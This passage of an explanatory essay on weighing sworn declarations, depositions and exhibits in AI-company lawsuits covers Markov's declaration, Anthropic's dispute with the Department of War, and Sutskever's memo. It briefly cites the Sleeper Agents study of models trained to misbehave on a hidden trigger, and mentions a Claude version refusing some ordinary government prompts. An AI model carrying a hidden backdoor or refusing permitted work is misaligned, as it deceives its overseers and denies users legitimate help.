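People who sign declarations also face less risk of prosecution than the wording suggests. Prosecutors seldom charge anyone over a declaration in a civil suit. The Department of Justice manual describes the case law on these declarations as "extremely limited" and mostly about whether courts can accept them. This is only modest evidence that liars have little to fear, because it could also mean that few witnesses lie. When prosecutors do bring charges, it is often because someone has found a record that contradicts the testimony. In 2008 they charged Detroit's mayor, Kwame Kilpatrick, with perjury over his testimony in a civil suit after the *Detroit Free Press* had published text messages that contradicted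 it. He pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. Staff at AI companies leave many messages and logs, so an executive who swears falsely about a documented event runs a greater risk than one who misstates a motive.

Smaller penalties may do more to deter false declarations. A federal judge can make a party pay the other side's costs for a declaration filed in bad faith, and a lawyer at trial can read the false paragraph aloud to the jury.

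An oath might also work on a person's conscience. In *Truth-telling under Oath* (2019), the economists Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues tested this with a laboratory game in Montpellier, France. One player saw the roll of a die and sent a message about it to a second player, who then chose a number. Both players' earnings depended on whether that number matched the roll, but only the sender knew how. Depending on the round, a successful lie could benefit the sender, the partner, both or neither. Before explaining what the experiment was about, the researchers asked some senders to sign a form headed "Solemn Oath", in which they swore to tell the truth throughout. Nearly all of them signed. The researchers also varied whether the instructions described the messages neutrally or called a false message a lie.

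In the main experiment, 240 senders made four decisions each. In a later version, 224 other senders made only one, so that nobody could excuse a lie by being honest in another round.

| Experiment | Instructions | False messages without oath | False messages with oath | Change in the odds of a true message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four decisions | Neutral | 34.2% | 30.4% | × 1.2 |
| Four decisions | Called a lie a lie | 25.4% | 17.1% | × 1.7 |
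| One decision | Neutral | 43.9% | 27.3% | × 2.1 |
| One decision | Called a lie a lie | 33.3% | 12.7% | × 3.4 |

The smallest of these effects could easily be chance, but the other three are probably real. A witness in a lawsuit is closer to the senders who read about lies, because the words "penalty of perjury" make clear what a false statement is. But the players were mostly students, who were paid about 11 euros on average. No one threatened them with prison, so the game measured only conscience. They also had to send a plain number, while a witness can spend weeks with a lawyer looking for a sentence that is true and still helps their side.

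In a related experiment, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (*Who'll stop lying under oath?*, 2020) had people declare earned income for tax. The oath reduced the number of people who lied a little but did not change the number who lied all the time. If witnesses behave the same way, an oath discourages them from shading the truth but does little to stop the determined liars a reader most wants to catch.

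The largest study of the idea had similar results. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game under one of 21 oaths or none. Ten of the oaths raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Experts failed to predict which oaths would work best, so we can't be very confident about how the courts' own formula would have done.

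A fair guess from all this is that an oath roughly doubles the odds that the speaker is sincere, which would raise a 50 percent chance of sincerity to about 67 percent. That increase is useful, but a sincere witness can still be wrong, and an oath doesn't make a witness's guesses more accurate.

### Todor Markov's three pages

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief in Musk's suit against the company. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, also signed a three-page declaration. In a passage Fortune (2025) quoted the same day, Markov called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticizing OpenAI. Futurism also quotes him as saying that Altman was "very likely lying to employees about a number of other important topics", including OpenAI's commitment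 to building safe artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Markov signed all of this under penalty of perjury, but only some of it describes things he saw or heard.

Markov could describe the agreements and the company's response to the controversy firsthand. Departing employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. According to Futurism, Altman told an all-hands meeting that he had not known about the clause. The claim that he said this deserves a lot of belief because many colleagues heard him and could contradict a false account, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to find someone who would.

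Markov's claim about what Altman knew is an inference. Soon after the meeting, Vox published leaked documents showing that Altman had signed off on the clause, and Markov concluded that Altman's denial was a lie. Markov may be right, but anyone who reads the documents can draw the same conclusion. The oath adds nothing here, because it only confirms that Markov believes it. The strength of the documents as evidence depends on how often chief executives approve legal papers without taking in every clause. Suppose Altman would certainly have approved the papers if he knew about the clause, and would have had a 50% chance of approving them if he had missed it. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, which is enough to raise suspicion but not to settle the question. An email in which Altman discussed the clause would be much stronger evidence.

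The remark about integrity is a judgment of character, and the claim about other topics depends on it. Federal courts generally do not let a party argue that someone who behaved badly once probably did so again, although a witness may give an opinion about another witness's truthfulness. Outside court the reasoning has some value, since people who lie about one thing are more likely to lie about another. But a denial about exit paperwork is weak evidence about OpenAI's commitment to safety, and neither outlet quotes Markov describing a test that OpenAI skipped or a result that it hid. The best-supported part of the declaration is also the most relevant to safety conduct, because an agreement that stops former staff from criticizing a company also stops them from warning the public about it.

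When he signed the declaration, Markov was working at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. That hardly matters for his account of what Altman said at the meeting, which others could check, or for the leaked documents, which readers can judge for themselves. It matters most for his judgment of Altman's character, because nobody can check it and his new employer could gain from the damage. But his distrust of Altman may have led him to take the job, since it would have given him a reason to leave OpenAI and only a handful of companies do the same kind of work. It makes sense to discount his judgment of Altman's character but accept his account of the meeting.

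### What Anthropic's officers swore about Claude

Companies' own declarations need the same sorting. A good recent example comes from Anthropic's suit against the Department of War, as the US government now calls the Department of Defense. In early 2026, the department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier from sensitive military systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo, which argued in part that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

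Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied this in a declaration on March 20. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a WIRED report, reports that he denied Anthropic had ever been able to switch Claude off, change how it works, block access to it, or affect or endanger military operations in any other way. Ramasamy and the company's chief science officer later gave the court a fuller account, summarized in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They declared that Anthropic has no access to a finished model after handing it over, so it cannot change the model, switch it off or see what the military types into it. To alter Claude's behavior, they said, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers would test before approving.

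Anthropic had a great deal to gain from this account, since it estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The account is still believable because the government was well placed to contradict it. The models ran on systems that the department and its contractors controlled, and the department said it was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious intrusions. The government had the means and the motive to find a remote switch if there was one, but it offered no evidence of one.

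Michael's own declarations support the same conclusion. On March 17, he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration on March 24, four days after Ramasamy's, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government may have decided it could win without the claim, in which case the omission means less. But Michael had sworn to the danger a week earlier and presumably wanted to keep the claim. When an opponent with access to the systems drops an accusation, that is stronger evidence than either side's oath.

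Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She called the evidence about access unrebutted and found that the department had misunderstood the technology, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up. Michael's memo could not create a factual dispute because no evidence supported its assertions. But Lin decided the case without a trial, so she called the evidence unrebutted without having seen anyone cross-examine Ramasamy. For the claims about how the department reached its decision, she used Ramasamy's declaration only as technical background and wrote that her conclusion did not depend on it. The government had itself relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing.

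Some of what the officers swore is also broader than what they could know or what the evidence supports:

- Ramasamy's denial covered any influence on military operations, but a company influences a model's behavior whenever it trains one. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with no need for remote access. The military used a different version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.
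- Ramasamy also declared that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" on Claude's performance from government customers. A witness can know only about the feedback that reached them.
- The declarations establish that the department tested each model, and the government never showed that the tests were inadequate. Whether they would catch a deliberately hidden behavior is a harder question. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave on a secret trigger and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior.

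Anthropic's reasons for the two restrictions bear more directly on its safety conduct. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and said this view came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats this as Anthropic's belief. No one disputes that the company took this position and kept to it under heavy pressure, which is good evidence that it was serious. The declarations show much less about what the company's tests found.

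Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave an account of a February 24 meeting with Hegseth that has fewer such gaps. She was in the room and declared that Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not describe its models as unsafe. Hegseth's staff also attended, and the government did not dispute any of her account.

None of this won Anthropic its other case, a challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington to a designation under a separate law. The government told that court that its decision had not depended on what Anthropic could do after deployment, a position Anthropic called "revisionist", according to MLex. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the company could justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk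 Label*. The court ruled against Anthropic on September 25, with one judge dissenting, and found "ample support" for the label (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The defeat is no reason to doubt Ramasamy on remote access, because the government had stopped relying on that point.

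### A sincere witness and a wrong citation

Sworn declarations can still contain errors, as Anthropic found in a different case. Music publishers had sued the company for training Claude on their song lyrics, and the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's records Anthropic should hand over. In April 2025 Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, signed an expert declaration on the statistics, citing an article in the journal *The American Statistician*. A lawyer for the publishers told the court that no such article existed.

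Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, explained that its team had found a real article as extra support for Chen's testimony and that one of its lawyers had asked Claude to format the citation. Claude gave the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, and the firm's manual check missed the mistake. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph from the declaration and said the problem undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

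Chen's statistical argument may have been sound, and another statistician could check it without trusting her. But she seems to have signed the declaration without looking closely at one of its references, which is a reason for some extra caution about the details that only she could confirm. There is no sign that anyone lied, so the threat of perjury was irrelevant. The citation had been in her signed declaration for about two weeks before an opposing lawyer tried to find the article.

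## Depositions and cross-examination

A deposition lets opposing lawyers question a witness in person, usually at a law firm with no judge present. If the music publishers had deposed Olivia Chen about her declaration, their lawyer could have asked whether she had read the article she cited. A deposition is therefore usually better evidence than a declaration by the same person, but how much better depends on who asked the questions and which ones went unanswered.

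### How a deposition works

Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2015 wording, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 30*) lets any party to a lawsuit depose any person, by subpoena if necessary. Every other party gets written notice so its lawyers can attend and ask questions, and the witness can bring a lawyer too. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition in *Musk v. Altman* on October 1, 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* lists twelve lawyers. Steven Molo questioned him for Musk and Sarah Eddy for OpenAI, Microsoft's lawyers also had a turn, and Simona Agnolucci represented Sutskever.

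Each side can take ten depositions without the judge's permission. Each deposition is limited to one seven-hour day unless the parties agree to more time or the judge allows it. Breaks don't count toward the limit, and Sutskever was still answering questions after eight in the evening. The limit affects what gets asked. When Eddy asked whether Sutskever had viewed the board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley as experts in AI safety, Agnolucci objected that the question was irrelevant and time was short. The two lawyers argued, and Eddy moved on without getting an answer.

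Most objections have no such effect. "Object to form", which appears throughout the transcript, means the lawyer thinks the question is badly put, for example because it is vague. The witness answers anyway, and a judge rules on the objection later if someone wants to use the answer in court. An objection is therefore hardly any evidence that the answer is unreliable. Lawyers must also keep objections short and avoid hinting at an answer. Agnolucci may have come close to hinting when Molo asked who was paying Sutskever's legal fees. She said "If he knows", and Sutskever replied that he wasn't sure. He may well have been unsure, since he then said it was probably OpenAI.

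A lawyer can prevent an answer only by instructing the witness not to give it. The rule permits this for three purposes: to protect a privilege (such as the confidentiality of talks with one's own lawyer), to enforce a limit the court has set, or to ask the judge to end or restrict a deposition that someone is conducting abusively. If a lawyer gives the instruction for another reason, the questioner can ask the judge to order an answer, but that takes weeks, which gives the witness time to prepare.

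Witnesses can also change their answers afterwards. If the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends, the witness gets 30 days to review the transcript and list any changes, including changes of substance, with reasons. The Ninth Circuit held in *Hambleton Bros. v. Balkin* (2005) that witnesses may use this procedure to correct their testimony but not to contradict it. The court reporter attaches the list to the transcript, so anyone quoting a deposition ought to look for it, though readers who have only an excerpt usually can't.

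A lawyer can depose a company as well as a person. Under Rule 30(b)(6), the lawyer lists the topics, which the two sides have had to discuss since 2020, and the company chooses someone to answer on its behalf. The witness must give the information that the company has or could reasonably find, even on work the witness had no part in. The witness may therefore know about a safety test only from what the company's lawyers said the week before. But the company prepared the answers knowing that an opponent could play them to a jury, and it would struggle to disown them later. This testimony may be more useful than one engineer's honest but partial memory for establishing, for example, who approved a release and which test results they had seen.

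*Use of Depositions in Federal Court*, by Callaghan, Sackman and Kenney, says jurors can see a deposition only if the party it is used against attended or had reasonable notice, and only if the judge would allow the same answers from a live witness. A lawyer can then use the deposition to contradict the witness on the stand, or play it in place of a witness who is unavailable. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Deposition in Hand, Party Need Not Testify at Trial* says a witness may be unavailable because they are dead, too ill to attend, beyond the reach of a subpoena or more than 100 miles from the courthouse. A lawyer can play the deposition of an opposing company's officer even if the officer is available, so Musk's lawyers could have played an OpenAI officer's deposition while that officer sat in the courtroom.

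### Who is asking

At trial, the side that calls a witness questions them first and normally has to ask open questions, such as "What happened next?" The other side then cross-examines and may ask leading questions, which suggest the answer. Cross-examination is supposed to be the harder test because the questioner wants to discredit the testimony.

Cross-examination isn't always hostile in practice. Musk's lawyers arranged Sutskever's deposition, so Eddy's questions for OpenAI were technically cross-examination. But Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. It was Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, who fought with Sutskever's lawyer. It is more useful to ask what the witness stands to gain if the questioner's side wins than to check which side called the deposition.

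Live testimony also differs from a deposition because a judge is there to rule on objections and can order an answer immediately. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI researcher, conceded under cross-examination that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Lawyers at trial can also draw on the earlier depositions. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested to Musk that his trial testimony about what he had read in a 2018 term sheet differed from what he had sworn earlier, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Lawyers can use one witness's testimony to question another. Musk's lawyers cited Sutskever, Toner and former chief technology officer Mira Murati when they cross-examined Altman, according to Axios.

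Jurors watched McCauley's recorded deposition on video, and Piedmont Exedra described her as nervous and at times halting, which a written transcript would have hidden. But nobody could ask her about anything that had come up since the recording, and the lawyers had chosen which segments to play. One advantage of depositions over trials is that the lawyers are still trying to find out what happened, so they ask more open-ended questions. Careful trial lawyers avoid questions whose answers might surprise them. Depositions therefore produce more answers like "I don't know", which often help show where a claim came from.

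### How Sutskever made the memo

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever sent OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, a 52-page memo about Sam Altman. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. The board fired Altman that November and reinstated him within days. Writers have relied on the memo as evidence ever since. It looks strong at first sight because Sutskever was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, and wrote it years before anyone asked about it in court.

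Sutskever testified that he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors and compiled the memo because one of them, most likely D'Angelo, or perhaps all three together, asked him to collect supporting screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo in a disappearing form because he worried about leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions vanish. He thinks Murati probably saw the final version, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it.

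He was also open about wanting the board to dismiss Altman, whose removal he had been considering for at least a year. So the memo argued for dismissal, and the people who would decide had asked him to support that case. This doesn't make its contents false, and he said he had been "pretty careful". But because the memo was one-sided by design, its omission of anything favorable to Altman isn't evidence that nothing favorable existed.

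Eddy asked where the memo's claims had come from, starting with one about Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran before working full time at OpenAI. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", including creating chaos and pitting people against each other. He agreed that he had heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He had not tried to verify it with Lightcap.

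Eddy then asked about Greg Brockman, who had worked at the payments company Stripe before OpenAI. The memo claimed that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Sutskever based this on what Murati had told him and had not checked with Brockman. When Eddy asked why not, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati.

Her questions about other parts of the memo, including a passage on the safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, mostly led back to Murati as well. The main exception was an episode involving Jakub Pachocki, a research leader at OpenAI.

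| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Did he check? |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, who was relating a conversation with Lightcap | He did not ask Lightcap |
| Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, against Murati | Murati | Eddy did not ask him |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati criticized him | Material that included Murati's own screenshots | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended the meetings |
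| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | He did not need to |

### What the answers do to the memo

After Sutskever's deposition, readers can no longer assume that he had looked into the two claims about earlier jobs. That assumption was reasonable before, because he was a chief scientist accusing a chief executive in writing. His answers don't show that either claim is false.

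To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks it 20 percent likely that Stripe forced Brockman out. If a colleague who has looked into the matter says so, a likelihood ratio of 5 might be fair, which raises the estimate to about 56 percent. If the colleague is only repeating what someone else said, the ratio might be 1.5, which raises it to about 27 percent. After Sutskever's testimony, the reader should lower the estimate from 56 percent to 27, but not below 20, because nothing he said makes it less likely that Stripe forced Brockman out.

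There is some evidence from elsewhere that Y Combinator did not fire Altman. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, wrote on X in May 2024 that it had asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI. He denied a November 2023 report in *The Washington Post* that he had pushed Altman out. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because being asked to choose can feel like being dismissed. But Graham's account contradicts the memo on why Altman left, which was the part of its claim that mattered most to the directors. Graham took part in the events, so his account is better evidence than a story that reached Sutskever through two colleagues, although he is also an old friend of Altman's.

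The answers also affect how many independent witnesses there are. McCauley told the jury that she had received dozens of pages of examples from Sutskever, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that jurors also watched a video deposition in which Murati testified against Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Murati all testified that they doubted Altman's honesty. But where McCauley learned something from the memo and Sutskever had learned it from Murati, Murati is the only source, and the three accounts count as one. Each witness also described their own dealings with Altman, which count separately.

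Sutskever also had some financial reason to give Eddy the answers she wanted, since OpenAI's lawyers wanted to weaken the memo and his shares would probably have lost value if Musk had won. But it was embarrassing to admit that he had helped remove a chief executive without checking some of the accusations, and he could easily have claimed to remember a quick word with Lightcap. Admissions of this kind, in which a witness says he didn't check a claim, are highly credible.

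Sutskever's testimony that hurt OpenAI deserves at least as much weight. At the deposition he confirmed that when he wrote the memo, he believed its accusation that Altman lied. At trial in May 2026 he again testified about a pattern of lying and said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said this even though he held billions of dollars in OpenAI shares. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* described him as coming to the company's defense, so he can't have been simply hostile either. The memo is therefore fairly credible about what Altman told him directly.

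### What the transcript leaves out

Molo asked Sutskever what he thought his OpenAI shares had been worth when the board fired Altman. Sutskever's attorney, Agnolucci, told him not to give a number, and he said he had to obey her. She cited his privacy and the question's relevance, neither of which is among the three purposes for which Rule 30 lets a lawyer instruct a witness not to answer. Molo pointed out that she had already designated the transcript highly confidential. Molo asked again near the end of the deposition and learned only that Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had gone up since he left in 2024.

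Reuters reported that Sutskever told the jury his stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion in November 2025, a month after the deposition, and about $7 billion by the time of the trial. The transcript, when it first became public, showed that he had an interest in OpenAI's success but not how large it was, so a reader might have guessed an amount a hundred times smaller.

Another gap is a second memo, similar to the first, that Sutskever wrote about Brockman and sent to the board. His lawyers had a copy, and Molo complained that nobody had given it to Musk's side. Agnolucci answered that Musk's side had known about it for some time and never requested it. Molo declared the deposition unfinished because of the memo and the blocked questions about money, and Agnolucci refused to bring her client back. Without the memo, it is hard to know how Sutskever divided the blame between Altman and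 Brockman.

The plain-text copy of Sutskever's deposition that circulates online has only 27 pages from a transcript of at least 353, or less than 8 percent. One stretch breaks off just after Molo asks why the board decided to resign and reinstate Altman, so the answer is missing. Someone also retyped the text, and a few lines in the arguments between lawyers seem to be out of order, so it would be sensible to check any quotation against the court's own copy. The 27 pages are good evidence of what Sutskever said on them, but he may have described much more firsthand evidence, or much less, on the missing pages, so they are poor evidence that he never said something.

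### Rosie Campbell's concessions

Campbell's testimony bears more directly on safety conduct. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI Readiness team, which prepared for the risks of artificial general intelligence. She left in 2024, after the company dissolved the team. Musk's lawyers called her as a live witness on May 7, 2026.

Answering their questions, she said people at OpenAI often talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, but the company became more focused on products. She said it had closed her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that about half of her team left rather than take other jobs at the company. She also said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's deployment safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit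 is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think this model posed a huge risk but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

OpenAI's lawyers then got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. This fitted their broader strategy, since Savitt had spent hours suggesting that Musk worried about safety mainly when someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Musk had tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial.

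The concession is useful against Musk but barely weakens Campbell's account of OpenAI, because a company can cut back its safety work and still do more of it than a competitor. It is also weak evidence about xAI, since Campbell had not worked there, and the word "speculative" reflects that. Her opinion still has some value because she knows the field, but the two companies' published tests are a better basis for comparing them.

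Two news reports give different impressions of Campbell's second concession under cross-examination. According to TechCrunch, she acknowledged that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI, but said that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission she had joined. Piedmont Exedra reports that she said computing power was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The first version supports OpenAI's argument that it had to raise money, while the second helps Musk. She may have been answering two different questions, one about building AGI and the other about making it benefit humanity, but only the full transcript would settle that.

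She also had to explain why she had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return in 2023. She told the jury she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. This is plausible, and it means her signature was not much of an endorsement of Altman. But she gave the explanation more than two years later, as a witness for Altman's opponent. A message from the week she signed would be better evidence of her thinking.

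None of these reports describes OpenAI's lawyers challenging her on the closing of the two teams or on the release in India. The lawyers may have thought those points were true, unimportant to a case about a charity, or not worth their limited time. A claim that nobody challenged in cross-examination has been tested less than one that held up when a lawyer tried hard to discredit it.

David Schizer, a law professor, testified after Campbell as an expert on nonprofits, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. Molo asked him to assume certain facts about OpenAI's safety reviews and then say whether a nonprofit's board should accept such conduct, and he said it should not. His answers are not evidence that those facts were true. Microsoft's lawyer cross-examined him about his ignorance of AI, but that was largely irrelevant because Schizer had claimed to know only how boards should behave.

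### Does cross-examination find the truth?

In experiments where psychologists know what really happened, cross-examination has done poorly at uncovering the truth. Judges still quote John Henry Wigmore's description of it as the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Wigmore, an American law professor whose 1904 treatise shaped the modern law of evidence, had no data to support this, and he conceded in the same discussion that a skilled lawyer can make the truth look like falsehood.

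For *I don't think that's what really happened* (2003), Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took children aged five and six to a police station. They first questioned the children about the visit neutrally, and later in the style of a cross-examining lawyer, with leading questions that challenged their answers. In the second interview, 85 percent of the children changed at least one answer, and about a third changed all of them. They changed correct answers as readily as wrong ones, so their accuracy fell.

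Adults do better, but cross-examination affects them too. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) showed adults a video of a crime and had them discuss it with someone who had seen a slightly different version. Some weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them. Most changed at least one answer, and overall they became less accurate.

If witnesses are as likely to back down from true answers as from false ones, then a witness backing down is no evidence about what happened, however dramatic it looks in the courtroom.

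An interviewer's suggestions can strongly influence answers even without a hostile tone. In *Lie for Me*, children watched a chemist perform a magic show, and an interviewer then bluntly asked them to say that the chemist had broken a test tube. Nobody had broken one, and no child had mentioned it unprompted, but 34 of the 54 children said it when asked. A week later, the children heard that the first interviewer had made mistakes, and only 13 of the 34 kept to the false story. This suggests that a second round of questions can correct errors as well as cause them, although the second interview was not a cross-examination.

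The size of these effects almost certainly doesn't carry over to AI executives. Unlike a six-year-old facing a stern adult, a witness like Sutskever has a lawyer, documents, practice at contradicting other adults, and 30 days to correct the transcript. Preparation also seems to matter a good deal. Zajac and colleagues found in later work that even brief practice with challenging questions helped children keep to their correct answers. Lawyers prepare professional witnesses for much longer, though this also teaches the witnesses how to say little.

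The kind of question matters too. The experimenters challenged people's memories of an event, while Eddy mostly asked Sutskever whom he had spoken to before writing something down. Little in this research suggests that adults falsely admit to skipping a check they had made. Wigmore seems most right about questions like Eddy's, which a witness can answer without remembering a scene in detail and whose answers other people can confirm. Lightcap, for example, could say whether Sutskever ever called him.

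The results apply better to conversations that nobody recorded. If a lawyer presses an engineer about someone's exact words in a safety meeting two years earlier, the engineer's memory is about as vulnerable as that of the adults who watched the video. Documents help only if they cover the point, and they can also mislead. Near the end of Sutskever's deposition, Eddy complained that Musk's lawyers had given Sutskever exhibits with highlighted passages, while the other lawyers had received clean copies. Molo agreed that the highlighting wasn't in the originals. A witness who reads a highlighted sentence and says "yes, that's right" may be remembering the event or only agreeing with what is written.

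*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* lists three conditions for cross-examination to protect against mistaken eyewitnesses: lawyers must know what causes errors, jurors must know enough to understand the questions, and jurors must be able to apply the answers to the case. Lawyers and jurors often fail to meet these conditions with ordinary eyewitnesses. Most of them are less familiar with safety testing at an AI company than with street robbery, so a lawyer may not know to ask how many tests the team ran or which version of the model it tested.

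There don't seem to be any experiments on executives who are shown their own emails while testifying, so the best rule for now is a rough one. A changed answer should count for little if the witness changed it only because a lawyer kept pressing. When the lawyer produces something the witness wrote at the time, readers should rely mostly on that document. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly showed Musk documents that contradicted his testimony, and a reader can compare those documents with his answers without judging how tired or cranky he seemed on the stand.

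## Internal documents as exhibits

Internal documents that an AI company's staff wrote before anyone sued are often the best evidence a lawsuit brings out. Such a document becomes an exhibit when a lawyer attaches it to a filing, shows it to a witness or offers it at trial. Reporters call it an exhibit at every stage, whether a court has checked it carefully or not at all.

### What each stage checks

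| Where the document appears | What someone has checked by then |
|---|---|
| Attached to a complaint | Nothing beyond the inquiry that the plaintiff's lawyer must make before signing |
| Attached to a motion | Someone has usually declared that the copy is genuine, and the other side can object to it |
| Marked for identification at a deposition | Nothing at first, because the number only shows which document the witness is discussing; the witness may then confirm or deny having written it |
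| Admitted at trial | The judge has ruled, or both sides have agreed, that jurors may consider it for at least one purpose |

Greg Brockman's private journal went through most of these stages. Musk's lawyers obtained it in discovery, questioned Brockman about it and attached pages from November 2017 to a court filing as Exhibit 43. The November entry became Exhibit 161 at trial, according to Cohen's *Wall Street Journal* column *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. Brockman's words hadn't changed between January and May, but by May OpenAI had had a chance to object, and jurors could hear him explain what he meant.

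An exhibit number doesn't mean a judge has admitted the document. In *Musk v. Altman*, lawyers had to number a document before they could show it to any witness. The resignation posts and the *Wall Street Journal* article that the judge excluded as hearsay both had trial exhibit numbers.

A message can also appear in a court filing without becoming evidence. Brockman said Musk texted him just before the trial that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Bloomberg reports that the judge refused to let OpenAI use the text because courts normally exclude settlement talks. Fast Company still listed it among the revelations from the courtroom, next to Brockman's journal, and named Altman rather than Brockman as the recipient.

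### How a document gets in

The side offering a document must first authenticate it by giving the court enough evidence that the document is what that side says it is (Justia, *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*). The standard is low. Brockman could identify his own journal, for example, and companies seldom dispute the authenticity of emails from their own servers. Authentication establishes only where a document came from. Nobody disputed that Sutskever wrote his memo about Altman, but he had not checked some of its claims.

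The document must then get past the hearsay rule, usually as an opposing party's statement. That category covers Brockman's words because Musk sued him personally, and it covers an employee's words about matters within the job. The speaker doesn't need personal knowledge of the events described. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), an employee of a wolf sanctuary who kept a wolf at home left his boss a note saying that it had bitten a child. He had not seen it happen, and the defense suggested that the boy had cut himself crawling under a fence. A federal appeals court still held that the jury should have seen the note. An AI company's manager who writes that "the safety team never signed off" may be repeating a rumor, but the message could still be admitted against the company.

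Only a party's opponent can use this rule. Musk could use it to offer an email in which an OpenAI employee wrote that a safety review went badly, but OpenAI could not use it to offer one in which an employee wrote that the review went well. OpenAI would need another exception, such as the one for business records, so trial exhibits tend to include more of a company's damaging messages than its flattering ones.

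The business records exception works best for routine records such as test logs. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad tried to use as evidence a statement its engineer had given after a fatal collision at a crossing. The Supreme Court refused to allow it because the statement's main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". A company's report on an AI incident could face the same objection if the company offered it in its own defense.

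When a judge admits a document only for a limited purpose, the judge tells jurors about the limit if a party asks, but people who read the document online do not get that instruction.

The rule of completeness limits selective quotation. For example, a suspect might tell police that he bought the murder weapon but sold it months before the killing. If prosecutors offer only the first half of that statement, the defense can require them to include the rest when fairness demands it. Since December 2023, the defense can do this even if the rest would otherwise be excluded as hearsay. The rule applies only in court, and nothing requires a lawyer to include the second half in a press release.

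None of these rules asks whether the document is true, so the author of an admitted email may still have been wrong.

### Why older documents often win

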